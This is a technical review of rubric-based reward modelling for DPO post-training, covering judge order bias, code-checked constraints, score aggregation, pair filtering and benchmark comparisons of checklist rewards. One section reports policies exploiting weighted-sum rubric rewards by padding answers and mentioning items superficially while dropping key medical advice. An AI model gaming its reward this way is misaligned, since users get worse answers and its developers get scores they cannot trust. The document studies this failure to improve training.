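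But a gatekeeper also makes a counting error more harmful. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced Rubric-ARM, gives an example in which the user wants exactly two paragraphs about the file-storage software Nextcloud, including the keyword "open-source". Both responses had two paragraphs, but only one had the keyword. Rubric-RM's judge miscounted that response as three paragraphs, failed it on the gatekeeper and chose the other. The rubric was correct on both requirements, so the error was entirely in the judging.

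Pairwise judges can also favour a response because of its position. Xu and colleagues tested several judges on six benchmarks with the responses in their original order, with every pair swapped, and with pairs swapped at random. For each benchmark, they took the difference between a judge's highest and lowest accuracy across the three arrangements.

| Judge | Separate rubric generator | Average difference (points) |
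|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | No | 22.1 |
| RM-R1-7B, DeepSeek version | No | 6.2 |
| RM-R1-7B, Qwen version | No | 4.6 |
| Rubric-RM | Yes | 2.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | Yes | 1.3 |

The worst result was RRM-7B's on pairs built from IFEval, where its accuracy was 29.6% in one order and 75.8% in the other. The two judges that work with a separate rubric generator were the steadiest, but the generator may not be the reason, because the judges also differ in their underlying models and training. Xu and colleagues credit the random ordering they used while training Rubric-ARM's judge. The measure somewhat understates order bias because it compares overall accuracy, and a judgement that becomes wrong after a swap can cancel out one that becomes right.

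When labelling pairs for DPO, Xu and colleagues show the judge each pair of responses in both orders and keep only the pairs on which the two verdicts agree. This doubles the number of judgments and removes verdicts that depend on position, but not errors that the judge makes in both orders.

Pointwise judging avoids order bias because the judge is given only one response at a time. It also gives each response a score that developers can compare with any number of others, whereas a pairwise judge needs several comparisons to rank more than two responses. But a pointwise judge has to apply the same standard in separate sessions, and can easily give the same grade to two responses that would look different side by side.

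### Checking countable requirements with code

Liu and Wang's ReVeR combines pointwise judging with code differently from the checklist method. Its judge, a 4-billion-parameter model, writes and runs Python while grading. It first reads the whole rubric and identifies the mechanical criteria, which a program could check from the response's text. These include word counts, capitalisation, forbidden terms and arithmetic. The judge assesses other criteria, such as relevance and quality of reasoning, by reading the response.

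The prompt tells the judge to put all the mechanical checks into one program. The judge can run up to three programs per response, with the extra runs meant for fixing errors or following up on a result. It then gives each criterion an explanation and a grade. A hard rule gets 0 or 1, and missing evidence counts as 0. A principle gets a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt describes what grades of 20, 40, 60 and 80 mean, and reserves grades above 95 for near-ideal responses.

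The benefit is clearest in a case where ReVeR and Rubric-ARM reached opposite verdicts, although both their rubrics required, as a hard rule, that the response contain the letter "p" at least 15 times. The user had also asked for a recommendation for a college with open enrolment and regional accreditation, but neither response named a college. Response A had 16 "p"s and response B had 13.

ReVeR's judge counted the letters with a program and preferred A in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's judge, which only reads the responses, preferred B in all three repeats, whichever response came first. It decided that only B had enough "p"s when A came first, and that neither had enough but B came closer when B came first. A filter that requires the same preference in both orders would have kept this wrong label, even though the two explanations contradict each other.

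In ReVeR, the judge sees the program's output before it grades the criterion, so a count of 13 should lead to a grade of 0. The checklist method instead averages the program's result with a separate guess. ReVeR's approach relies on the judge writing a program that works. Liu and Wang trained the judge on examples that a larger model produced with only one run allowed, and 29% of the programs in those examples crashed or ran out of time. That is a good reason to allow repairs, but only a visible failure triggers one, so a program that runs but counts the wrong thing may go unnoticed.

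In the college example, one of ReVeR's hard rules required any factual claims about the recommended college to be accurate. Both responses got full credit for it, although neither recommended a college. This is a weakness in the rubric, because a response can earn a point by skipping part of the task.

### Combining the grades

Viswanathan and colleagues combine the grades with a weighted mean. If $s_i$ is the grade on criterion $i$ and $w_i$ is its importance weight, the reward is

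$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Under this formula, a high grade on one criterion can make up for a low grade on another. ReVeR's formula prevents this between hard rules and principles. If $h$ is the number of hard rules that a response meets and $\bar{p}$ is its average grade on the principles, the score is

$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

Grades on the principles add at most 100/101 to the score, slightly less than meeting one hard rule does. Principles therefore affect how two responses rank only when both meet the same number of hard rules.

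Suppose the hotel request from *InFoBench* has a rubric with three hard rules and one principle. Response A leaves out the "CUSTOMER" prefixes but has an excellent summary. Response B includes the prefixes but has a weak summary. A hard-rule grade of 100 in the table counts as 1 in ReVeR's formula.

| Criterion | Type | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten one-sentence reviews | Hard rule | 100 | 100 | 100 |
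| Five positive and five negative | Hard rule | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Each begins with "CUSTOMER" and a number | Hard rule | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Summary captures the sentiment and key points | Principle | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| **Weighted mean** | | | **87.9** | **81.8** |
| **ReVeR's score** | | | **2.89** | **3.40** |

The weighted mean for A is $(10{,}000 + 10{,}000 + 0 + 9{,}000)/330 = 87.9$, and for B it is $(10{,}000 + 10{,}000 + 3{,}000 + 4{,}000)/330 = 81.8$. The ReVeR score is $2 + 90/101 = 2.89$ for A and $3 + 40/101 = 3.40$ for B. Both calculations use the same judge verdicts, but they produce opposite preference labels, so DPO would train the policy towards A with the weighted mean and towards B with ReVeR.

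The weighted mean's ranking depends on a weight that the rubric generator made up. A scores 50 points higher than B on a principle with a weight of 100, but 100 points lower on a hard rule with a weight of 30. If the hard rule's weight were above 50, the weighted mean would also rank B higher.

ReVeR's formula doesn't need weights, but it treats all hard rules as equally important. A response that misses the main request but meets two minor formatting rules beats one that meets the main request but misses both formatting rules. The score also depends on how the generator divides up the requirements, because "ten one-sentence reviews" would count double if it were written as two rules. A response that meets one extra hard rule wins even if it scores zero on every principle.

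Some evidence supports ranking hard rules first. Across Liu and Wang's reward-model benchmarks, about 41% of pairs tied on hard rules, and in these pairs the average principle grade favoured the better response only 58–59% of the time. This judge's principle grades are therefore weak evidence of which response is better, and it seems unwise to let them outweigh a requirement that the judge has checked with code. However, pairs that tie on hard rules may simply be harder to judge. A fairer test would apply both formulas to the same verdicts and train a policy on each set of labels.

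### Changing only the aggregation

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closest to such a test. It changed how the criteria were combined while keeping the criteria and the training algorithm fixed. It used online training with GRPO rather than DPO, and mostly medical questions rather than instruction following. The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B.

The study measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that doctors agreed on, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. An AI judge scored both. The table shows averages over three training runs.

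| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose but appropriateness fell by more than half. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in a long text. A version trained to write 42% less still scored only 27.1 on appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Changing the criteria's weights didn't help either (25.3).

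The grouped reward divides the criteria into a few sets, and a set earns its combined weight only if the response meets every criterion in it. In a weighted sum, meeting a criterion with a weight of 1 always adds 1. In a group of three such criteria, meeting one adds only $3 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.12$ on average if the response has a 20% chance of meeting each of the other two, but 2.43 if each chance is 90%. A response therefore gains more by finishing a nearly complete group than by meeting easy criteria in groups it is unlikely to complete. In the hotel example, grouping the three hard rules would leave B at 81.8 and reduce A to 27.3.

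Strict all-or-nothing scoring may not be necessary, though. The single overall score, which the judge gave after reading the entire rubric at once, did at least as well as the groups. The study's own method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as one description and adds a condition that makes it fail. ProRubric scored 36.8 on appropriateness with all-or-nothing grades and 36.3 with partial credit. None of the better-scoring versions grade each criterion alone and add up the results.

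This comparison isolates the effect of the arithmetic less well than the hotel calculation, where the verdicts stay the same. Asking for one verdict on a group of criteria, or one score for a whole rubric, also changes the judge's task, and the judge may assess the same criterion differently alongside others. Some of the improvement could come from this change in task rather than from the arithmetic. None of the alternatives restored appropriateness to its level before training.

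The effect also varies by subject. The weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, other ways of combining the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. The medical figures may not apply to requests about word limits and formats, where many criteria are separate requirements that the user asked for.

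Online training gives a policy repeated opportunities to find and exploit easy criteria, so the damage could be smaller with a fixed set of DPO pairs. To test the reward without any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculated the scores. Mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as rewording an answer changed it. When the same criteria were grouped, the first edit lowered the reward by 0.3 points and the second by 0.8. Grouping therefore removed the bonus for superficial mentions but still barely penalised the loss of the key advice. The weighted sum would distort DPO labels too, because an answer that drops the key advice and mentions one more item would typically become the chosen response.

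## From scores to preference pairs to a trained model

DPO trains on preference pairs, so a developer has to turn rubric scores into pairs by sampling responses to each instruction, choosing two to compare, and deciding which pairs are worth training on. These choices affect the trained policy even when the rubric and the judge stay the same.

### Sampling and pairing

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the policy writes two responses to each instruction at a temperature of 1.3. At a temperature of 1, the policy picks each next word with the probability it assigns to that word. Higher temperatures make it pick unlikely words more often, so the two responses are more likely to differ in quality. The response with the higher weighted mean score becomes the chosen response. Viswanathan and colleagues then rank the pairs by their largest score gap on any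 single criterion and keep the top 40%. If each of the 130,000 instructions supplies one pair, about 52,000 pairs remain.

A temperature this high also produces gibberish. Two of the paper's three example pairs contain a response that breaks down partway. One is the mangled Spanish translation described earlier, and the other is an answer to the dyspraxia question that slips into Chinese in its first sentence. The checklist judge scored that answer 13.6 and a normal one 83.6, which is a large gap. But the scalar reward model Skywork and a holistic judge also ranked this pair correctly, and the policy would rarely make such a mistake at an ordinary temperature. Pairs like this probably teach the policy little about following instructions, though three examples are too few to show how common they are.

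Xu and colleagues also sample two responses for Rubric-ARM. They apply the both-orders filter from the previous section, then train with the standard DPO loss.

For ReVeR, Liu and Wang sample eight responses and score each one twice. They average the two scores and divide by the highest score the rubric allows, to get a score from 0 to 1. The best complete response becomes the chosen response and the worst becomes the rejected one, and they keep the pair if the two scores differ by more than 0.05. This left about 20,400 pairs. Their online experiments used about 21,600 instructions from the same collection, so the threshold probably removed no more than 6% of the pairs.

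Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, use one model for every step. Their method, POP, is a form of self-play, meaning that the model creates its own training tasks as well as its own answers:

1. The model reads a document and writes an instruction based on it, along with a reference answer.
2. It writes 32 responses to the instruction without seeing the document.
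3. It reads the document, the reference answer and ten of the responses, and writes a rubric of up to five weighted criteria.
4. It grades each response 0, 1 or 2 on every criterion, and the weighted mean gives a score from 0 to 2.
5. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.

When the model acts as a judge, the document gives it information it didn't have when it answered. Huang and colleagues discard malformed outputs, pairs with equal scores, and pairs whose lengths differ by more than 100 words. In the instruction-following experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2,502 of 4,096 instructions remained after filtering.

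| System | Responses per instruction | Chosen and rejected | Condition for keeping the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklists | 2 | Higher and lower weighted mean | In the top 40% by largest gap on any one criterion |
| Rubric-ARM | 2 | Winner and loser of a direct comparison | Same winner in both orders |
| ReVeR | 8 | Highest and lowest score | Gap above 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| POP | 32 | Highest and lowest score | Different scores, lengths within 100 words |

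POP's training raised the model's strict prompt-level IFEval score from 70.3% to 72.3% and its Arena-Hard win rate from 50.1% to 53.8%. The IFEval gain is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The Arena-Hard gain is clearer. These standard errors come from repeating the evaluation three times, so they don't capture variation between training runs.

### What the filters remove

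Dropping near-ties removes the labels most likely to be wrong, because a small grading error can reverse the order of two close scores. The checklist filter does this only in part, because it uses the largest gap on a single criterion, while the label depends on the overall score. The two answers to the hotel request in the previous section differ by 100 points on the "CUSTOMER" prefix, the largest possible gap, but their weighted means are 87.9 and 81.8. The filter would keep this pair even though a modest change in one weight would reverse its label.

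Viswanathan and colleagues compared their filter with one based on the gap in overall scores. The two gave nearly the same results on FollowBench and InFoBench when they discarded 20% or 40% of the pairs, and performance fell sharply with both when they discarded 90%. They conclude that training benefits from some harder pairs, in which the responses are closer in quality. Another explanation is that the policy had less training. With their usual settings of two passes over the data and 1,024 pairs per update, 52,000 pairs give about 100 updates, while 13,000 give about 25. Training on a random sample of 13,000 pairs would help to separate the two explanations.

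ReVeR's threshold of 0.05 is strict for two responses that meet the same number of hard rules. With three hard rules, the maximum score is $3 + 100/101 = 3.99$, so the gap has to exceed about 0.2 on the original scale. Two responses that tie on the hard rules must then differ by more than 20 points in their average principle grade. The required difference is about 10 points with one hard rule and 30 with five. Requiring a large difference seems sensible, since the judge's principle grades were only weak evidence of which response was better. When one response meets one more hard rule than the other, the gap usually clears the threshold easily. For example, the hotel answers, with ReVeR scores of 3.40 and 2.89, have a normalised gap of 0.13.

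Requiring agreement in both orders removes many random errors as well as errors caused by position. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time in each order, and its errors in the two orders are independent. Both verdicts are right for 56% of pairs and both are wrong for 6%. The filter keeps about 62% of the pairs, and 90% of those have the correct label. Real errors are often not independent, as the college example showed.

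Taking the best and worst of many responses also makes labels more reliable, because the two are usually far apart. Huang and colleagues tested this on medical questions with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write its own rubrics and rank the same responses. The two rankings of all the responses to a question agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.34, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. But GPT-4o-mini agreed with the order of the chosen and rejected responses 85% of the time. When it graded with rubrics written by medical experts, the correlation was 0.27 and the agreement on pairs was 79%. Both percentages count ties as agreement, so they somewhat overstate it.

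Pairing two random responses with different scores trained a worse policy than pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Ranking the responses in between more accurately didn't help. When a pairwise judge replaced the pointwise one, the correlation with GPT-4o-mini's ranking rose from 0.34 to 0.44, but agreement on the extreme pairs stayed at about 84%, and the trained policy was no better. The disadvantage of POP is that it grades up to 32 responses to get one pair, while the checklist method grades five for each pair it keeps.

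POP drops pairs whose responses differ by more than 100 words, which limits length bias. Judges often favour longer responses, so the best of 32 may be longer than the worst for reasons unrelated to quality, and DPO would then teach the policy to write more. The filter doesn't eliminate this bias, because the chosen responses could still be 60 words longer on average. It can also discard pairs that are useful for instruction following. If a user asks for fewer than 50 words and one response complies while the other runs to 300, the filter removes a pair that would have taught the policy to respect the limit.

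### What the DPO update uses

In the DPO loss from the first section, let $\Delta = s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)$ be the log-ratio gap, meaning how much further training has raised the chosen response than the rejected one, on a logarithmic scale. The loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and its gradient is

$$-\beta \, \sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

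The bracket gives the direction that makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is the gradient weight, which determines how strongly this pair affects the update. With $\beta = 0.1$, the values are:

| Log-ratio gap $\Delta$ | $\beta\Delta$ | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 (untrained policy) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
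| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. When a pair's gap reaches 20, its weight has fallen to less than a quarter of its initial value, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy hasn't yet learned. A gap of 20 multiplies the odds of the chosen response by about 485 million, but over 200 words that is a factor of only about 1.1 per word.

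The first row of the table shows why wrong labels can be harmful. Suppose the policy has learned from other pairs to include the "CUSTOMER" prefixes, and one mislabelled pair has the response without them as chosen. The gap for that pair becomes negative and its weight rises towards 1, so DPO gives the most weight to the pair that contradicts the others. A few wrong labels among thousands will do little harm, but the loss cannot distinguish them from correct ones.

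The DPO loss uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the gap, so inflated scores can't distort the update. In POP's medical data, the policy gave its chosen responses an average of 1.79 and its rejected ones 0.51, while GPT-4o-mini, using its own rubrics, gave them 1.04 and 0.63. The policy's own scores probably exaggerate the difference.

DPO also discards the reasons for the label. Under ReVeR's formula, the hotel answer with the prefixes and a weak summary beats the one with an excellent summary and no prefixes. The judge's output records which rule decided the comparison, but the DPO update makes the whole winning response more likely relative to the losing one, including the weak summary. The policy can learn that the prefixes mattered only from many pairs in which the chosen responses tend to follow explicit rules and other qualities vary. Pairs that differ in little except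 one requirement are therefore more informative than their scores indicate.

### Keeping the chosen response likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. A gap of 20 could mean that the log-probability of the chosen response rose by 15 and that of the rejected one fell by 5, or that both fell, by 30 and 50 respectively. The loss is the same, but in the second case the policy has moved probability from both responses to other text, which the judge may never have graded. This can easily happen when the two responses share much of their wording, because making the rejected one less likely also affects the words they have in common.

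One remedy is to add a term that rewards the policy for making the chosen response likely in absolute terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

Liu and Wang use this likelihood term with $\lambda = 0.2$. The added loss rises when the log-probability of the chosen response falls, so the model is now penalised for lowering the probabilities of both responses. The term's strength depends on $\lambda$ and on whether the software sums or averages the log-probability over the words in the response. For a 300-word chosen response, the term's initial gradient with respect to the summed log-probability is four times that of DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ if the software sums, and 1/75 of DPO's if it averages.

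The likelihood term is the supervised fine-tuning loss applied to the policy's own best responses. It ignores the rejected response, so on its own it can't teach the policy what to avoid. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on only the chosen responses from their medical data, the result was worse than with DPO. The likelihood term also makes the quality of the chosen response matter more. If all eight samples break the user's word limit, with DPO the policy can still learn from the difference between the best and the worst, but the likelihood term trains it to imitate a response that fails.

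### Losses that don't compare pairs

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an offline method that trains on single responses labelled good or bad. In its simplest form, the loss is $1 - \sigma(\beta[s_\theta(y) - z])$ for a good response and $1 - \sigma(\beta[z - s_\theta(y)])$ for a bad one, where $z$ estimates how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model. Training pushes $s_\theta(y)$ above $z$ for good responses and below it for bad ones.

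KTO requires a developer to decide which rubric scores are good enough, whereas DPO requires only that one of two scores be higher. KTO therefore suits a list of hard rules, where a response that meets them all is good and any other is bad. It suits a pairwise judge less well, since the winner of a comparison may still be poor. SimPO, another alternative to DPO, keeps the pairs but drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per word, which makes the loss less sensitive to length.

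*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (CRPL) tests DPO and KTO on the same data. It tests how much the choice of pairs matters, but not rubric scores, because its labels come from verifier programs. A strong model, DeepSeek v3.1, extracts the requirements that code can check and rewrites the instruction with one of them changed. The changed requirement can be stricter or looser than the original, overlap with it, or contradict it.

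Suppose the original instruction asks for at least five bullet points and the altered version asks for between three and seven. A response with nine points satisfies only the original, one with four satisfies only the altered version, and one with six satisfies both. The nine-point response is preferred to the four-point one under the original instruction, and the labels are reversed under the altered one. The policy therefore has to use the instruction, because it can't learn from these two texts that longer or more polished responses are better in general. The researchers also pair the response that satisfies both versions with each of the other two.

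One method uses a separate program for each requirement and keeps a program only if it gets at least five of six test cases right. On 108 responses to IFEval instructions, these programs wrongly failed 15 responses and wrongly passed none. A single program for the whole instruction wrongly failed 34 and passed none, while an AI judge wrongly failed 29 and passed 4. Policies trained on labels from the three methods followed 85.4%, 84.0% and 80.8% of the IFEval instructions in full, respectively. This limited evidence suggests that accepting bad responses harms training more than rejecting good ones.

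The main experiment compares CRPL with three other ways of building pairs. Rejection sampling pairs a response that passes the checks with one that fails. From Complex to Simple has a stronger model correct the policy's responses. AutoIF generates new instructions along with the code to check them. Each dataset has 12,000 examples, and the scores average two accuracy measures on four test sets.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | Qwen2.5-7B, KTO | Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | Llama-3.1-8B, KTO |
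|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 52.8 | 52.8 | 55.3 | 55.3 |
| Rejection sampling | 53.4 | 50.4 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| From Complex to Simple | 54.2 | 53.4 | 58.2 | 56.5 |
| AutoIF | 55.5 | 54.3 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| CRPL, IFEval instructions | 62.4 | 59.0 | 64.6 | 63.3 |
| CRPL, IFBench instructions | 60.9 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 61.8 |

DPO beats KTO in eight of the ten comparisons and scores 1.8 points higher on average across all ten. The difference averages 3.1 points on the CRPL data and 0.9 on the rest. That makes sense if much of CRPL's value lies in the contrast within each pair, which KTO doesn't use directly. The choice of data matters more than the loss. Replacing rejection sampling with CRPL's IFEval data adds between 6 and 9 points for every model and loss tested.

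However, these averages overstate CRPL's advantage. One of the four test sets consists of altered instructions that CRPL itself generated. Another is a held-out fifth of IFEval, which has the same types of constraint as the IFEval instructions used for training. With DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, CRPL's IFEval data raised the share of held-out IFEval instructions followed in full from 71.2% to 90.7%, compared with 74.1% for AutoIF. CRPL's lead was much smaller on the two less familiar tests. On IFBench, which has different types of constraint, CRPL reached 32.0% and AutoIF 31.3%, from a starting point of 26.5%. On FollowBench, CRPL reached 55.4% and AutoIF 52.5%, from 50.9%.

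DeepSeek v3.1 also wrote the responses in the DPO and KTO experiments, so the policy was partly learning from a stronger model's text. When the policy wrote its own responses over several rounds of DPO, the IFEval version of CRPL reached 57.5 on Qwen2.5-7B and 59.3 on Llama-3.1-8B, about half the gain it made with DeepSeek's responses. In Huang and colleagues' medical experiment, by contrast, DPO on GPT-4o-mini's responses produced a worse policy than DPO on the policy's own responses. They suggest that DPO works poorly on text the policy would be unlikely to write. The two studies differ in their tasks, models and labels, so they don't establish whose responses a developer should use.

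CRPL's gains also depend on how much room a model has to improve. Qwen3-8B already followed 89.4% of the held-out IFEval instructions in full, and this barely changed after training, to 89.1% or 89.8% depending on the data. Its IFBench score rose from 25.6% to 29.6% after training on the IFEval data and to 28.5% after training on the IFBench data. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct improved on both benchmarks. Its IFBench score rose from 33.2% to 36.1% with the IFEval data and to 41.6% with the IFBench data.

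## Checklist rewards compared with scalar reward models, general AI judges and fine-tuning

CRPL varied how researchers build the pairs. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* varies which reward labels them. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO several times on WildChat instructions, each time using a different reward to pick the better of two responses. They had first removed conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than two turns. The rewards were:

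- Skywork, a scalar reward model with 27 billion parameters.
- ArmoRM, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters.
- UltraFeedback ratings. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rates each response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty, and the score is the average of the four.
- A holistic judge. The same 72-billion-parameter model gives each response an overall score from 0 to 100, averaged over 25 samples.
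- Candidate-based checklists, graded by the same model and by verifier programs.

For the scalar reward models, the researchers kept the 40% of pairs with the largest score gap, to match the share kept for checklists. They also fine-tuned a copy of the policy on responses written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (distillation). This baseline helps test whether checklists help only because they pass on the knowledge of a much larger model.

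The table gives percentages. The figures in brackets adjust Arena-Hard for length and formatting, and AlpacaEval for length.

| Training | IFEval, mean | IFEval, strict prompt-level | InFoBench | FollowBench, hard | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 (42.8) | 33.5 (36.2) |
| Distillation | 69.8 | 64.1 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 (29.2) | 36.1 (33.3) |
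| DPO, Skywork | 76.4 | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 (50.3) | 44.8 (41.5) |
| DPO, ArmoRM | 76.0 | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 (46.4) | 37.6 (38.1) |
| DPO, UltraFeedback ratings | 74.6 | 69.1 | 80.0 | 70.1 or 72.6 | 52.8 (47.9) | 33.7 (38.7) |
| DPO, holistic judge | 75.2 | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 (44.4) | 28.8 (33.4) |
| DPO, checklists | 78.6 | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 (48.4) | 36.2 (37.1) |

The paper reports a mean IFEval score of 76.0 for Skywork, but Skywork's four IFEval scores average 76.4. The two figures for UltraFeedback on FollowBench reflect an error in the paper, discussed below.

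Only the checklist policy improved on all five benchmarks. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* repeats this claim and reports the same headline gains of about 4 points on FollowBench, 6 on InFoBench and 3 on Arena-Hard. It adds that checklist rewards can also improve Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct when these models are trained off-policy, on responses they didn't generate.

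### Where checklists lead and where Skywork does

Checklists lead most clearly on FollowBench, where they beat both scalar reward models and the holistic judge by at least about 5 points. Other margins are tiny. On IFEval's strict prompt-level measure, the rise from 72.5% to 72.6% is one more prompt out of 541. On InFoBench, the lead over ArmoRM is about 14 questions out of 2,250.

A lead of 14 questions is well within the variation between evaluations. When Liu and colleagues scored the published checklist model themselves, they got 81.5% on InFoBench instead of 84.1%. Their table also gives 76.0% for the untrained policy instead of 78.1%. The gain from training is similar with either pair of scores, at 5.5 or 6.0 points, but the lead over ArmoRM is too small to conclude that checklists are better on this benchmark.

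Nearly all of the InFoBench gain comes from the harder half, where the checklist policy rose from 76.0% to 84.0%, compared with a rise from 82.7% to 84.2% on the easier half. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no instruction training, scores 77.4% on the harder half, more than the instruction-trained version. Some of the improvement may therefore be the policy recovering an ability that its earlier training had weakened.

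The Skywork policy's strict prompt-level score on IFEval fell by 4.5 points, but its loose score rose from 75.0% to 75.8%. Loose scoring ignores an opening line, a closing line and asterisks, so the policy apparently still met the constraints about as often as before, but more often added text or formatting that broke them. The checklist policy shows a milder version of this pattern, with its loose score rising by 2.3 points and its strict score by only 0.1. The strict score matters to users who need output in an exact format, and none of these rewards improved it meaningfully.

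Skywork did best on general quality. It beat checklists by 44.8% to 36.2% on AlpacaEval and by 4.4 points after adjusting for length, so longer responses explain only about half of its lead. ArmoRM and the UltraFeedback ratings also beat checklists on the length-controlled measure. On Arena-Hard, Skywork led by half a point, or about 2 points after adjusting for style. The paper's title is therefore too broad. Checklists were better than these reward models for training the policy to follow explicit constraints, but not for producing the answers that an AI judge rates highest. Skywork and ArmoRM also pick the better response more often than checklist scores do on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

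Distillation did worse than any of the DPO runs on most measures. It lowered IFEval by 7.5 points and Arena-Hard by almost 19. For FollowBench the paper gives two different averages, 69.9% and 71.1%, both slightly below the starting point. These results are good evidence that access to a larger model's answers isn't enough to produce the checklist gains, but weaker evidence against fine-tuning in general. Imitating a stronger model shouldn't normally lower Arena-Hard that much, and a likely explanation is that this run overwrote some of the policy's existing instruction training. Different settings or a smaller dataset might have lowered the scores less.

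### FollowBench by number of constraints

The hard satisfaction rates by number of constraints are as follows.

| Constraints | No training | Skywork | ArmoRM | UltraFeedback, as printed | Holistic judge | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.4 | 79.6 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.6 |
| 2 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 82.9 | 81.1 | 83.5 | 85.2 |
| 3 | 72.3 | 67.4 | 69.0 | 62.4 | 62.4 | 75.8 |
| 4 | 62.2 | 62.9 | 63.9 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 65.1 |
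| 5 | 54.4 | 56.5 | 49.7 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 61.8 |
| Printed average | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 72.6 | 70.3 | 75.3 |

Checklists improved the policy at every level, with the largest gain, 7.4 points, at five constraints, as one would hope from a reward that grades each requirement separately. The losses with the other rewards were less regular. With Skywork, the policy lost almost 8 points on instructions with one constraint but gained 2 on those with five. With the holistic judge, it lost nearly 10 points at three constraints and little or nothing at other levels. Such swings between neighbouring levels suggest that the results for any one level are very noisy.

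The UltraFeedback column can't be right as printed. Its last three figures are the same as the holistic judge's, and its five figures average 70.1, not 72.6. Someone probably copied the three figures into the wrong place. The soft satisfaction rates at level three were 82.5% for the UltraFeedback policy and 75.7% for the holistic judge's policy, so identical hard rates at that level and the next two are very unlikely.

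If only those three cells are wrong, 72.6 may be the true average. But 72.6 is also the UltraFeedback policy's soft rate at level five, so it could be a copying error. FollowBench's third measure counts how many levels in a row a policy passes, starting from the first. UltraFeedback scores 2.98 on it, between the holistic judge (2.95, with an average hard rate of 70.3) and the untrained policy (3.05, with an average of 71.4). That suggests a true average of about 71. However, the two measures don't track each other closely, since ArmoRM scores 3.10 but averages 70.4.

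Checklists beat the UltraFeedback ratings on FollowBench with either figure, by 2.7 points if 72.6 is correct and by 5.2 if 70.1 is. It is unclear whether the UltraFeedback ratings helped or harmed the policy on that benchmark. The claim that only checklists improved every benchmark doesn't depend on this, since the UltraFeedback policy got worse on IFEval.

### The holistic judge as a control

Skywork and ArmoRM differ from the checklist reward in size, training data and type of output. The holistic judge is a much closer control, because it uses the same 72-billion-parameter model, a nearly identical prompt and the same 25 samples, but no checklist. The scoring prompt describes what each grade means. For instance, a response gets 75 if it is acceptable at a professional level but could be slightly better, and 0 if it has even one error that undermines the purpose of the question.

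Training on this judge's labels without a checklist made the policy worse on the main measure of all five benchmarks, slightly on some and substantially on others. With the checklist, the policy improved on all five. It beat the policy trained without the checklist by 3.4 points on IFEval, 8.0 on InFoBench, 5.0 on FollowBench, 3.6 on Arena-Hard and 7.4 on AlpacaEval. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the paper that the checklist itself matters, although the two procedures also differ in some smaller ways.

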